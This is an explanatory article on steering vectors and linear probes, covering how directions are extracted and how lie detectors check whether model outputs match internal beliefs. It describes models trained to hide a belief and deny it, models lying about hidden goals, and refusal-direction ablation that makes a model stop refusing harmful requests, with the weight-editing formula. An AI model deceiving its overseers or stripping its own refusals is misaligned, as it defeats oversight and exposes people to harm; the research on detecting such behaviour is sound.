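# Steering vectors and representation engineering: reading and editing what language models do, and checking whether their outputs match what they represent as true

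## What a direction in a model's activations is, and how an output can differ from a belief

Representation engineering is the study of reading and changing a language model's behaviour through its activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes while it processes text. Researchers usually leave the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. They look for a direction in the activations that is associated with a concept such as honesty, sentiment or refusal. They can use that direction as a probe, by measuring how far the activations lie along it, or as a steering vector, by adding it to the activations while the model runs.

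AI safety researchers are particularly interested in using probes to check whether what a model writes agrees with what it represents as true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give the usual reason in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A capable model with a hidden goal would be extremely hard to tell from an honest one by its behaviour, so checking the model's internals might catch what its text does not reveal.

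### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens, computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, appends it and starts again. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers. In each layer, attention carries information from one token to another, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately.

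Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a running vector, the residual stream, from which every layer reads and to which every layer adds its result. After layer ℓ, the residual stream at one token is therefore a plain sum:

h(ℓ) = embedding + (attention output + MLP output) of layer 1 + … + (attention output + MLP output) of layer ℓ

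An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. In most work on directions, this list is the residual stream at that point. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Information that a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, so layer 30 can still read what layer 10 computed. The individual entries of the list have no special role, though. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect honesty to be represented by entry 412 alone, so researchers look for directions that combine many entries.

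### One vector as a score and as an edit

A direction is a vector in activation space used to measure or change one property of an activation. The dot product of the activation and the direction measures the property. It is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The dot product is positive when the activation points partly the same way as the direction, zero when the two are at right angles, and negative when the activation points partly the opposite way. For example, a toy activation h = (2, −1, 3) and a direction v = (1, 0, 1) have a dot product of 2 + 0 + 3 = 5.

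A linear probe is such a score with a cut-off. The usual form is logistic regression, in which the researcher fits a direction and an offset to labelled examples so that the score is high for one class and low for the other. A fixed formula then turns the score into a probability. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), when a property does not come in degrees, the size of the score is better read as how strongly the input suggests the property to the model than as how much of the property is present.

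To steer, one adds the same vector, multiplied by a steering coefficient c, to the activation: h becomes h + cv. The new score is

v · (h + cv) = v · h + c‖v‖²

where ‖v‖² is the dot product of v with itself. With c = 2, the toy activation becomes (4, −1, 5) and its score rises from 5 to 9. The rise is the same for every text. Ablation takes out the component of the activation along v by subtracting (v · h / ‖v‖²)v, which leaves (−0.5, −1, 0.5) and a score of exactly zero.

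Steering suits the architecture because the residual stream is already a sum. The steering vector is one more term in that sum, and later layers process it the same way they process the output of earlier layers. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues subtracted a model's activations on the prompt "Hate" from those on the prompt "Love" and added the difference while the model ran on the words "I hate you because". This changed the model's continuation from an insult to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

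Adding the direction to the activations is guaranteed to change the score, but whether it also changes the text depends on what the later layers do with it. A probe may well have found a direction that tracks honesty in its training examples but that no later layer uses. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) warn that a vector that is good for detecting a concept may not necessarily control it. They put more trust in a reading method whose vectors also steer the model, because intervening gives evidence about causes that correlation alone doesn't provide.

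The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions, with a concept's intensity represented by length along its direction and concepts combined by adding their vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the strong form as h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where h is the activation vector, each φ is the direction of one concept, and each α is the strength of that concept in the text. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists "a linear probe can measure the concept" and "adding a steering vector can modify it" as separate versions of the claim.

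### Grading a probe

A classifier gives each case a score and raises an alarm when the score is above a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. At a rate of 1%, a monitor that checks 10,000 honest answers raises about 100 false alarms. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) set the threshold of their own probe so that it flagged 1% of a collection of ordinary answers, then counted how many lies it caught.

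AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a classifier's performance without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, a lie detector with an AUROC of 0.9 scores a random lie above a random honest answer 90% of the time.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose 5% of honest answers score above every lie and the other 95% score below every lie. The AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold strict enough for a false positive rate of 1% is above the scores of all the lies, so the monitor catches none of them.

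An out-of-distribution test checks a direction on a different kind of data from the kind used to find it. For example, a researcher might fit a probe on trivia questions and test it on coding sessions. Every study of lie detection relies on such tests to some degree. As Cooney and colleagues observe, nobody has a collection of transcripts from the most concerning models, highly capable ones that lie strategically about their goals, so researchers have to extrapolate from other data.

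### What "belief" means here

"Belief" is a working term in this literature. A model believes a statement if it represents the statement as true in the current context. To show this, researchers need some evidence beyond the answer they are checking.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) splits a transcript into the model's final response and the context, which is everything before the response, including any reasoning the model wrote out. Under its definition, the transcript contains a knowing falsehood if the response asserts at least one statement that the model, given that context, believes to be false. The same sentence can therefore be a lie from one model and honest from another, and it doesn't matter whether the sentence is actually true. For example, a model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" in order to mislead has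 produced a knowing falsehood, even though its answer is correct.

Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any one of three kinds of evidence for belief.

A statement has contextual evidence when the context clearly supports it. For example, a tool reports that three tests failed, but the model tells the user that all of them passed. Anyone who reads the transcript can label this case, and the label holds for any competent model, so large datasets are easy to build.

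Neutral elicitation applies when the context contains pressure or an incentive to deny a statement. The researcher removes the pressure, changes as little else as possible, and checks whether the model now asserts the statement with high probability. Cooney and colleagues used a version of this for a set of prompted lies. They kept only the trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and took the correct answer as a sign of what the model believed.

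This inference assumes that the model's belief stays the same when the prompt changes, which may not always be true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's model, in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. They found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim, but not when the instruction was "Pretend you are Qwen". They conclude that the plain instruction had probably changed what the model believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest answer, even though comparing it with the model's answer under a neutral prompt would have led us to classify it as a lie.

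Researchers credit a model with a training-instilled belief when it predicts a body of training text well and could not do so without having absorbed a certain fact. These beliefs include common knowledge from the original training and secrets that researchers train in on purpose. Cooney and colleagues, for instance, trained a model to assume every user is a woman and to deny making that assumption. The model used feminine endings when it translated a user's sentence into French, but when the user asked directly, it answered that it had no information about the user's gender.

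The translation matters because training can also produce a reflex, where the model says something without a matching belief. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it or may have only learned to say the words, and it isn't lying in either case. If a model's behaviour also fits the secret on a task that doesn't ask about it, a reflex is less likely, though not ruled out.

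Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood contextual if the transcript alone is enough to show that it is false, and introspective otherwise. A model's false denial of a hidden goal is introspective, because labeling it requires knowing whether that model has the goal. Access to activations could add most in introspective cases, since someone who reads only the visible answers has no evidence to judge them by.

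None of the three criteria uses activations, which is a strength because labels derived from activations would be a poor standard for grading a classifier that also reads activations. Cooney and colleagues still see a circularity, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it states already amounts to detecting a lie. Researchers can therefore build test sets only from lies that some method can expose in some setting, and these may be easier to catch than other lies.

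### Mistakes, guesses and roles

False outputs are often not lies. Zou and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, which is whether a model's outputs match the facts, from honesty, which is whether they match what the model believes. A model whose training data ends before an election may honestly name the wrong winner, and a comparison of its output with its belief should not flag the mistake. A wrong guess is different because the model has no settled view and states one of several possible answers. It is not a knowing falsehood either, since the model did not believe the answer was false.

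False statements that a model makes while playing a role on request are harder to classify. Smith and colleagues took a scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, that casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all documents were safe, but surrounded the line with stage directions about its posture and steady voice. When asked to stop role-playing, the model almost always dropped characters like this one. Everything in such a performance could count as knowingly false, or as fiction, which asserts nothing and so cannot be false. Smith and colleagues leave the question open, but it matters in practice because role play is among the easiest ways to get a model to produce untruths for a test set, and a classifier that does well on such a set may have learned to recognise acting.

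Deception requires trying to make someone else believe something false, so a model that knowingly recites a false sentence on instruction is not deceiving. A model can also deceive with true but misleading statements, which Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude from what their probes are meant to find.

A validity classifier uses a model's activations to predict whether an output agrees with what the model represents as true. The name is not standard. Zou and colleagues and Cooney and colleagues use "lie detector", Smith and colleagues use "deception detector", and "deception probe" and "truth probe" are also common. Some of these names imply that the classifier does more than compare output with belief, especially "deception detector", which implies that it detects intent.

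### Origins

Probes came before steering vectors. Researchers in language processing developed them, as Barez and colleagues recount, to find out what a network's activations hold about linguistic structure. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted linear classifiers to many layers of image-recognition networks and compared these probes to thermometers, because they measure a network without affecting it. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. The term "steering vector" goes back to *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, by Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022). They froze the weights of a small GPT-2 and used gradient descent, which improves a solution in small steps, to find a vector that would make the model produce a chosen sentence. Each sentence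 needed a new search, and the method recovered the sentences almost perfectly. They also averaged the vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative review sentences, and used the difference between the two averages to turn negative reviews into positive ones. In 2023, Turner and colleagues removed the need for a search with activation addition, which makes a vector by subtracting one prompt's activations from another's. They traced the idea to arithmetic on word vectors and to image generators in which a shift along one direction produced a smile. Later that year, Zou and colleagues introduced the name "representation engineering" for work that combines reading and control. Their main example was honesty, and they used the same vectors to score a model's honesty token by token and to change it.

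## How steering vectors are extracted and applied

To make a steering vector, researchers run the model on texts that show a concept and texts that do not, record the activations at a chosen token and layer, and compute a direction that separates the two sets. They add a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model generates text, and check that the behaviour has changed and the text is still fluent.

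Small choices in how a steering vector is extracted or applied can determine whether steering works. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, report that hundreds of concepts that had seemed impossible to steer became steerable after slight changes to the tokens and layers used.

### Writing the contrast pairs

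A contrast pair is two texts that differ, as far as possible, only in the concept of interest. The best-known method is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) applied to Meta's Llama 2 chat models in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The two texts in each of their pairs contain the same multiple-choice question but end with different answers. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. One text ends with the letter for "yes", which counts as corrigible (willing to accept correction), and the other with the letter for "no". Everything before the letter is identical, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels the question's contribution.

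The letters "A" and "B" produce different activations whatever the question is. If the corrigible answer were always A, this difference would not cancel, and the resulting vector would partly be a vector for the letter A, so the dataset has to mix the letters. Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations and saw a separate cluster for each letter. They also checked that the activations separated by behaviour, and used this to judge whether a dataset was likely to give a working vector.

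The contrast can also come from an instruction. Zou and colleagues took true statements, told the model to be honest or dishonest about them, and recorded activations at every token of the response. For concepts such as utility (how good a situation is for someone), they asked the model to consider how much of the concept was in a text, using a template that ends just before the model would state the amount. The direction was much less accurate when they gave the model the texts without the template.

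Some researchers don't use matched pairs. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared 128 harmful instructions with 128 unrelated harmless ones and relied on averaging to cancel differences in topic. In *In-Distribution Steering*, Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) sorted prompts by whether the model showed the behaviour on its own, because activations at an appended answer letter may be distributed differently from activations on a prompt.

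The vector captures everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts, whatever their format, so its meaning depends on which texts are used. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a refusal direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and found that the directions differed. The directions for safety refusals were close to one another and further from those for requests the model lacked the ability or information to fulfil.

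### Choosing the token and the layer

Most methods keep the activations of a single token, usually the last one, because attention can carry information to it from the whole text. Panickssery and colleagues used the answer letter. Arditi and colleagues used the template tokens that a chat system inserts between the user's instruction and the model's answer.

Davarmanesh and colleagues measured how much this choice matters on 512 concepts, including fears, moods, personas and fields of expertise. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for its thoughts on statements such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts began with an instruction, for example to play someone who is afraid of marriage. All the prompts ended with the same four template tokens. With the same model, texts and extraction method throughout, vectors from the first of these tokens steered about 75% of the fears successfully, while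 vectors from the third steered about 10%. For moods, the success rate was 73% with the first token and 99% with the third.

With four candidate tokens and 32 layers, there are 4³² ways to pick one token per layer, far too many to test. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead picked, at each layer, the token with the most attention to the added instruction. This raised the success rate across all concepts to 78%, from 49% when they used the third token at every layer. Two further changes raised the rate to about 95%. They replaced the labels 1 and 0 with the amount of attention to the instruction, since an instruction may activate the concept more strongly in some prompts than in others. They also steered only the layers where that attention was significantly high.

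Steering usually works best at middle layers. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 of 32 in the smaller Llama 2 model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the larger one. In the smaller model, the activations for refusal and non-refusal examples were still mixed at layer 9 but had separated by layer 10. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compared four places within each layer and got the best results from the residual stream after both attention and the MLP had added their outputs.

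Arditi and colleagues chose their steering vector by its effect on behaviour. They computed a candidate for every combination of layer and template token, tested each on validation instructions, and kept the one that best removed refusals when ablated and caused refusals when added, while otherwise changing the model as little as possible.

### Computing the vector

The mean-difference vector is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. For N pairs,

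v = (1/N) Σᵢ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

where h⁺ᵢ and h⁻ᵢ are the activations on the positive and negative text of pair i.

Suppose that activations have only two entries, that two positive texts give (4, 1) and (2, 3), and that two negative texts give (1, 2) and (−1, 0). The averages are (3, 2) and (0, 1), so v = (3, 1). The point halfway between the averages is (1.5, 1.5), and its score, the dot product with v, is 6. A classifier can use this score as its cut-off. It would label a new activation (0.5, 1) negative, because that activation scores 2.5. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this rule is the same as choosing the nearer average. Here the new activation is 0.5 from the negative average and about 2.7 from the positive one.

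Adding v to the new activation gives (3.5, 2), which scores 12.5, well above the cut-off and between the two positive examples' scores of 9 and 13. Ablating v instead subtracts (2.5/10)v from the original activation and gives (−0.25, 0.75), which scores 0.

**Principal components.** Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Zou and colleagues apply it to the differences within pairs:

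v = first principal component of the vectors (−1)ⁱ(h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

The factor (−1)ⁱ reverses every other difference so that PCA, which begins by subtracting the average, does not remove the part the differences share. In the toy example the differences are (3, −1) and (3, 3). Without the factor, subtracting their average, (3, 1), leaves (0, −2) and (0, 2), and PCA returns (0, 1). This direction does not separate the positive examples, which score 1 and 3 along it, from the negative ones, which score 2 and 0. If we reverse one of the differences first, subtracting the average leaves (3, 1) and (−3, −1), and PCA recovers the direction of v.

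The method also works on differences between unlabelled texts, because their signs are mixed anyway. It still needs a few labels to determine which end of the direction corresponds to "honest" and which layer works best.

**Classifier weights.** The weight vector w of a logistic-regression probe can also serve as a steering vector. The probe estimates the probability that an activation h is positive as 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where b is the offset. Training chooses w to separate the classes, so adding w may not move one class onto the other. In the toy example, without a penalty on large weights, the direction of w approaches (1, 1), which gives the widest gap between the classes, although moving the negative average to the positive one requires adding (3, 1).

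In Zou and colleagues' tests on the concept of utility, logistic regression found the direction that classified held-out texts most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing that direction changed the model's behaviour very little. The mean difference performed best overall across their reading, steering and removal tests.

Im and Li compared the methods on seven behaviours in a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters, always at layer 13, and chose the best coefficient for each on validation data. On average, the steered model picked the target answer 75% of the time with mean-difference vectors, 57% with classifier weights and 53% with PCA. When the model wrote free text, classifier weights had the larger effect on three of the seven behaviours. Im and Li also prove that the mean difference is optimal in a least-squares sense. Their result for PCA needs some caution, because their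 formula doesn't reverse any of the differences. As they note, it has no solution when every pair differs by the same vector, which ought to be the easiest case.

Im and Li found that the classifier's vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the mean difference but was much shorter. Length probably doesn't fully explain why the classifier's vector steers less well, because the mean difference still did better when Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, searched for the best strength for each kind of vector separately. They tested LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and scored answers on being both true and informative. The score was 30.5% without steering, 34.8% with classifier weights and 42.3% with the mean difference.

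**Vectors optimised by gradient descent.** Researchers can also search for a vector by its effect on the output:

v = the vector that maximises log P(target text | prompt, with v added to the activations)

Gradient descent can optimise a steering vector v while the model's weights stay fixed, as in the work of Subramani, Suresh and Peters. The optimisation can make a chosen text more likely, or it can make a text less likely, such as the opening words of a refusal. It needs only one prompt, so it is useful when nobody knows which prompts trigger a model's bad behaviour and therefore can't write the positive examples for a contrast set. But the result depends heavily on the prompt used. Vectors optimised on different prompts for the same behaviour can point in almost unrelated directions, and some work far better than others on new prompts.

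**Recursive feature machines.** Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, fit a nonlinear predictor to the activations and then extract a direction from it. The predictor is kernel regression, which estimates the label of a new activation from the labels of training activations, with more weight on similar ones. The similarity of activations x and z is

K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / B)

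where B sets how fast similarity falls with distance and the matrix M sets how much each direction counts. At first M is the identity matrix, so all directions count equally. After fitting the predictor f, the algorithm computes its gradient at every training activation, which is the direction in which the predicted label rises fastest, and builds a new M from these gradients:

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

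It then refits the predictor with the new M, so that differences along influential directions count for more, and repeats the process. The steering vector is the top eigenvector of the final M, the direction to which the predictions are most sensitive. If a concept occupies several dimensions, the next eigenvectors can also be used to detect it.

To detect a concept, Beaglehole and colleagues score a text's activation at every layer and train a second predictor on the scores. On HaluEval, a set of texts with and without hallucinated content, this reached 93.8% accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B. The PCA method of Zou and colleagues reached 77.3%, and GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, reached 65.2%. Logistic regression combined over layers in the same way reached 93.5%, so the nonlinear step contributed little. In a harder test, they used directions from question answering to detect hallucinations in general.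 Recursive feature machines with a linear second stage reached 84.6%, compared with 84.0% for linear regression at both stages and 78.6% for linear regression on the best single layer. Combining layers seems to explain most of the gain over a single layer. The test measures whether activations reveal a hallucination in a text the model reads, not whether the model itself is lying.

For steering, they added one vector at every layer. They steered models towards particular human languages, programming languages and Shakespearean English, and combined concepts by adding their vectors, for example to get dishonest answers in verse. They found that earlier contrastive methods could not steer some of these concepts. Davarmanesh and colleagues used vectors from recursive feature machines when they measured the 49% success rate with a fixed token, so this method also depends on where the activations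 come from.

The extraction methods need different amounts of data and computation:

| Method | Data | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Hundreds of pairs for Panickssery and colleagues; 128 texts of each kind for Arditi and colleagues | Forward passes only; under five minutes on one GPU for a CAA vector |
| First principal component | Typically 5 to 128 texts, with a few labels to fix the sign and layer | Forward passes, then PCA |
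| Classifier weights | Labelled texts; Li and colleagues report that as few as 40 are enough to find useful directions | Forward passes, then a small fit |
| Gradient descent | As little as one prompt and one target text | Repeated forward and backward passes through the model |
| Recursive feature machine | As few as 64 labelled prompts per concept, according to Beaglehole and colleagues | Forward passes, then several rounds of kernel regression per layer |

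### Filtering out topic and style

A mean difference also picks up accidental differences between the two sets of texts. If most of the cheerful examples are about holidays, the cheerfulness vector will also push the model towards writing about holidays. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, try to remove the effect of these accidental differences by comparing the target concept with several others at once.

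They first compute δ, the average activation for the target concept minus the average of all the concepts' averages. For each concept c, they then compute a matrix S_c that describes how far its activations spread from that common centre in every direction. The next step is to form

A = S_target − r · (average of S_c over the other concepts)

and take its top k eigenvectors. These are directions along which the target's activations spread widely and those of the other concepts do not. The number r sets how heavily to penalise spread in the other concepts. The steering vector is the part of δ that lies within these k directions:

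v = WWᵀδ

where the columns of W are the eigenvectors. If every concept's texts vary along the holiday direction, the projection should remove most of it.

To test this, Xenos and colleagues planted a confound by building training sets for ten concepts in which about 90% of the texts came from one cluster of topics. The score of the unfiltered vector δ fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2, and its cosine similarity with the planted topic direction was 0.85, where 1 means the same direction. The filtered vector scored 0.543, with a similarity of 0.07. Deleting the topic direction by hand, which requires knowing what it is, gave a score of 0.583.

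When Xenos and colleagues tuned k and r for each concept, the method also beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four sets of concepts. With k and r fixed, its lead was less consistent, and another method did slightly better on personality traits in two of the three models. The filter also needs labelled texts for several other concepts, and can only remove variation that those texts contain.

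### Choosing the coefficient

Adding a mean-difference vector with a coefficient of 1 moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one. In the larger Llama 2 model, Panickssery and colleagues found that this raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and that a coefficient of −1 lowered it to 0.45. But adding the vector for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60. Both human readers and GPT-4 rated free text as worse when the coefficients were larger.

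Researchers usually try several steering strengths on validation data. Li and colleagues found that the TruthfulQA score first rose with the strength of the intervention and then fell. Under strong steering, the model more often answered "I have no comment", which is never false but gives no information.

Coefficients from different papers are not comparable. Li and colleagues measure strength in standard deviations of the activations along the direction and choose 15 for their main setting. Davarmanesh and colleagues typically use values between −1 and 1, on many layers at once. Xenos and colleagues scale a vector of length 1 by a fraction of the length of each token's activation.

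### Adding, ablating and steering on a condition

**Addition to the residual stream.** CAA adds its vector at one layer, to every token after the user's prompt. Arditi and colleagues also add theirs at one layer, but to every token including the prompt. Beaglehole and colleagues steer every layer, so later layers receive activations that the earlier additions have already changed. Zou and colleagues warn that this can weaken vectors computed in advance. When they compute vectors afresh for each input, they therefore work from the earliest layer upwards and calculate each vector with the earlier changes in place.

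**Addition to selected attention heads.** Each attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel and add their outputs to the residual stream. Li and colleagues train a linear probe on every head of LLaMA-7B to distinguish true from false answers. Many heads do no better than chance, while the best reaches 83.3% accuracy. Inference-time intervention shifts only the K heads with the most accurate probes:

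x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + Σ Qₕ(aₕ + ασₕθₕ)

Here x is the residual stream, aₕ is the output of head h, and Qₕ is the matrix that carries that output into the stream. The direction θₕ runs from the head's average activation for false answers to its average for true ones, σₕ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α is the strength of the shift. For heads outside the top K, θₕ is zero. In the main setting, K was 48 out of 1,024 heads. Shifting all the heads gave a best score of 35.4%, compared with 42.3% for shifting only the selected heads.

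The shift is the same for every token, so its total effect in each layer is to add one constant vector to the residual stream. Li and colleagues note that storing this vector in the model's bias terms, the constants its layers already add, allows steering with no extra computation.

Torop and colleagues steer the queries and values inside attention heads. A head compares the current token's query with a key from each earlier token to decide how much attention each one gets, then adds up the tokens' values in those proportions. Shifting the queries changes the proportions, and shifting the values changes what is added up. Shifting all the keys by the same vector has no effect, because it changes every comparison for a given query by the same amount and leaves the proportions unchanged. Steering queries, values or both gave the best result in 13 of their 16 experiments.

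**Ablation.** Arditi and colleagues ablate the refusal direction at all layers and tokens, because a later layer could otherwise write it back into the residual stream. To make the change permanent, one can replace every matrix W that writes to the stream with W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW, where r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, and treat any output biases the same way. The edited model behaves exactly as the original would with the direction ablated at run time. With the refusal direction removed, the model mostly stops refusing harmful requests.

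A score of zero does not necessarily mean that a concept is absent. In the toy example, the negative texts score 1 on average, so ablation pushes an activation slightly past that average. In a real model, typical negative activations may score far from zero, and ablation would then produce activations unlike any in the negative set.

**Steering that depends on the input.** *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that CAA adds the same vector regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present. Adding v to the toy activation (4, 1), which is already positive, raises its score from 13 to 23, far above any example in the data. One remedy is to ablate the direction and then add a fixed amount, so every activation ends up with the same score.

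Another is to steer only when a probe's output passes a threshold. In the toy example, we could leave any activation that scores 6 or more alone and raise the others only to 6. The activation (0.5, 1) would then need a coefficient of only 0.35. MERA, a method from Vogels and colleagues, uses a calibrated threshold and steers more strongly when the probe predicts a larger error.

One method sets the coefficient separately for each token and layer, using the largest value that keeps the steered activation within the region where 95% of the positive training activations lie. On average over seven datasets, it steered better than CAA with a fixed coefficient in all six models tested in the paper that introduced it, and better than MERA in five. It still made some results worse, including those of one Qwen model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

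The vector can also vary by input. Zou and colleagues run each input twice, once with an instruction to be truthful and once with an instruction to be untruthful, and steer with the difference between the two activations. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, this raised the accuracy of the smaller Llama 2 chat model from 31.0% to 47.9%, while a fixed vector reached only 34.1%. However, the method takes more than three times the computation for every answer. They also trained a small add-on to the model's weights to imitate the effect, which reached 42.3% with almost no extra computation when the model runs.

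### Checking the effect and the fluency

The simplest way to measure the behaviour is to ask multiple-choice questions and read off the probability the model gives the target answer. For free text, Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 10 how strongly each answer showed the behaviour. Arditi and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". An answer without such phrases may still be harmless or incoherent, so they also used a classifier to judge whether answers contained harmful content.

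Researchers usually measure fluency by how well the steered model still predicts ordinary text. Inference-time intervention raised LLaMA-7B's average prediction error on web text (its cross-entropy) from 2.16 to 2.48. Li and colleagues also measured how far the intervention shifted the model's next-token probabilities. Panickssery and colleagues tested their steered models on MMLU and found no significant drop in performance.

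Researchers have to measure effect and fluency at the same coefficient, because a method can look strong at a setting that ruins the text. For emotions and personality traits, Xenos and colleagues report the strongest effect among settings that keep both fluency and relevance to the prompt above 85%. They used another language model for most of the scoring. When 23 people rated 296 of the texts, their ratings ranked the methods in the same order.

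A random direction is a useful control, because adding any large enough vector changes what a model writes. Li and colleagues tuned the steering strength separately for random directions and for the mean-difference direction. Random directions raised the TruthfulQA score by only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 11.8 for the mean difference.

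## How a direction becomes a validity classifier

A direction gives every token a score. To use these scores to classify a whole answer, researchers have to choose how to label the training examples, which tokens to read, how to combine their scores, and at what score to flag the answer.

### What the labels mean

A probe learns whatever distinction its labels mark, which in the simplest case is between true and false statements. Such a probe tracks whether the model represents a text as true, but its training data need not include any lies by that model.

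Other labels are based on whether the model was instructed to lie. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt a probe of this kind that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had designed at Apollo Research in 2025. Its training data pairs statements of fact with a system prompt (text that sets up the conversation) containing an instruction to be honest or to deceive. The last five words of each statement are removed, and the probe learns from the last five tokens that remain. The removed words are often the ones that make the statement true or false, so a model told to lie has often not yet written the lie at that point. The probe could therefore learn to recognise the instruction, and miss a model that lies without one.

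Hollinsworth and colleagues' dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts labelled for knowing falsehoods. In about three quarters of them, a question and answer are followed by a further question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The reply is "Yes" or "No", and the label depends on whether that reply is false. "Yes" is false after a deceptive answer and true after an honest one, and the reverse holds for "No". If all four combinations of answer and reply are equally common, a probe has to relate the reply to the first answer, because neither alone predicts the label.

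The transcript alone determines every FIBS label, and Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. However, the models they probed wrote almost none of the text, and only 5.5% of the transcripts include reasoning.

Labels that depend on inferring a model's belief can be much noisier. One public test set labels a model as lying if it answers a question about hazardous knowledge correctly under harmless phrasings and incorrectly under a harmful one. Cooney and colleagues checked the answer key with another model and found disagreements on 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest, so even a perfect lie detector would score badly against these labels.

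### Contrast-consistent search

People can only label claims they can check. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding a truth direction without labels. CCS uses the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

For each question, they write one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and record the activation at the last token of each. The two sets of activations differ because the words differ, so they subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and do the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training looks for the direction and offset that minimise the average of

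L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving every text a probability of 0.5. The second term, the confidence loss, penalises this by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. It wouldn't work alone either, because a probe could then give both texts a probability of zero.

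| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

To answer a question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and predicts "yes" if the result is above 0.5. The loss is the same if true and false swap places, so it can't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever orientation gave the higher accuracy.

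CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy on that model did not fall.

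The main objection is that many features other than truth minimize the same loss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves this for any binary feature h of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so both losses are zero and the probe predicts h. CCS can therefore learn any feature that the probe can combine with the "Yes" or "No" ending into a signal that flips between the paired texts.

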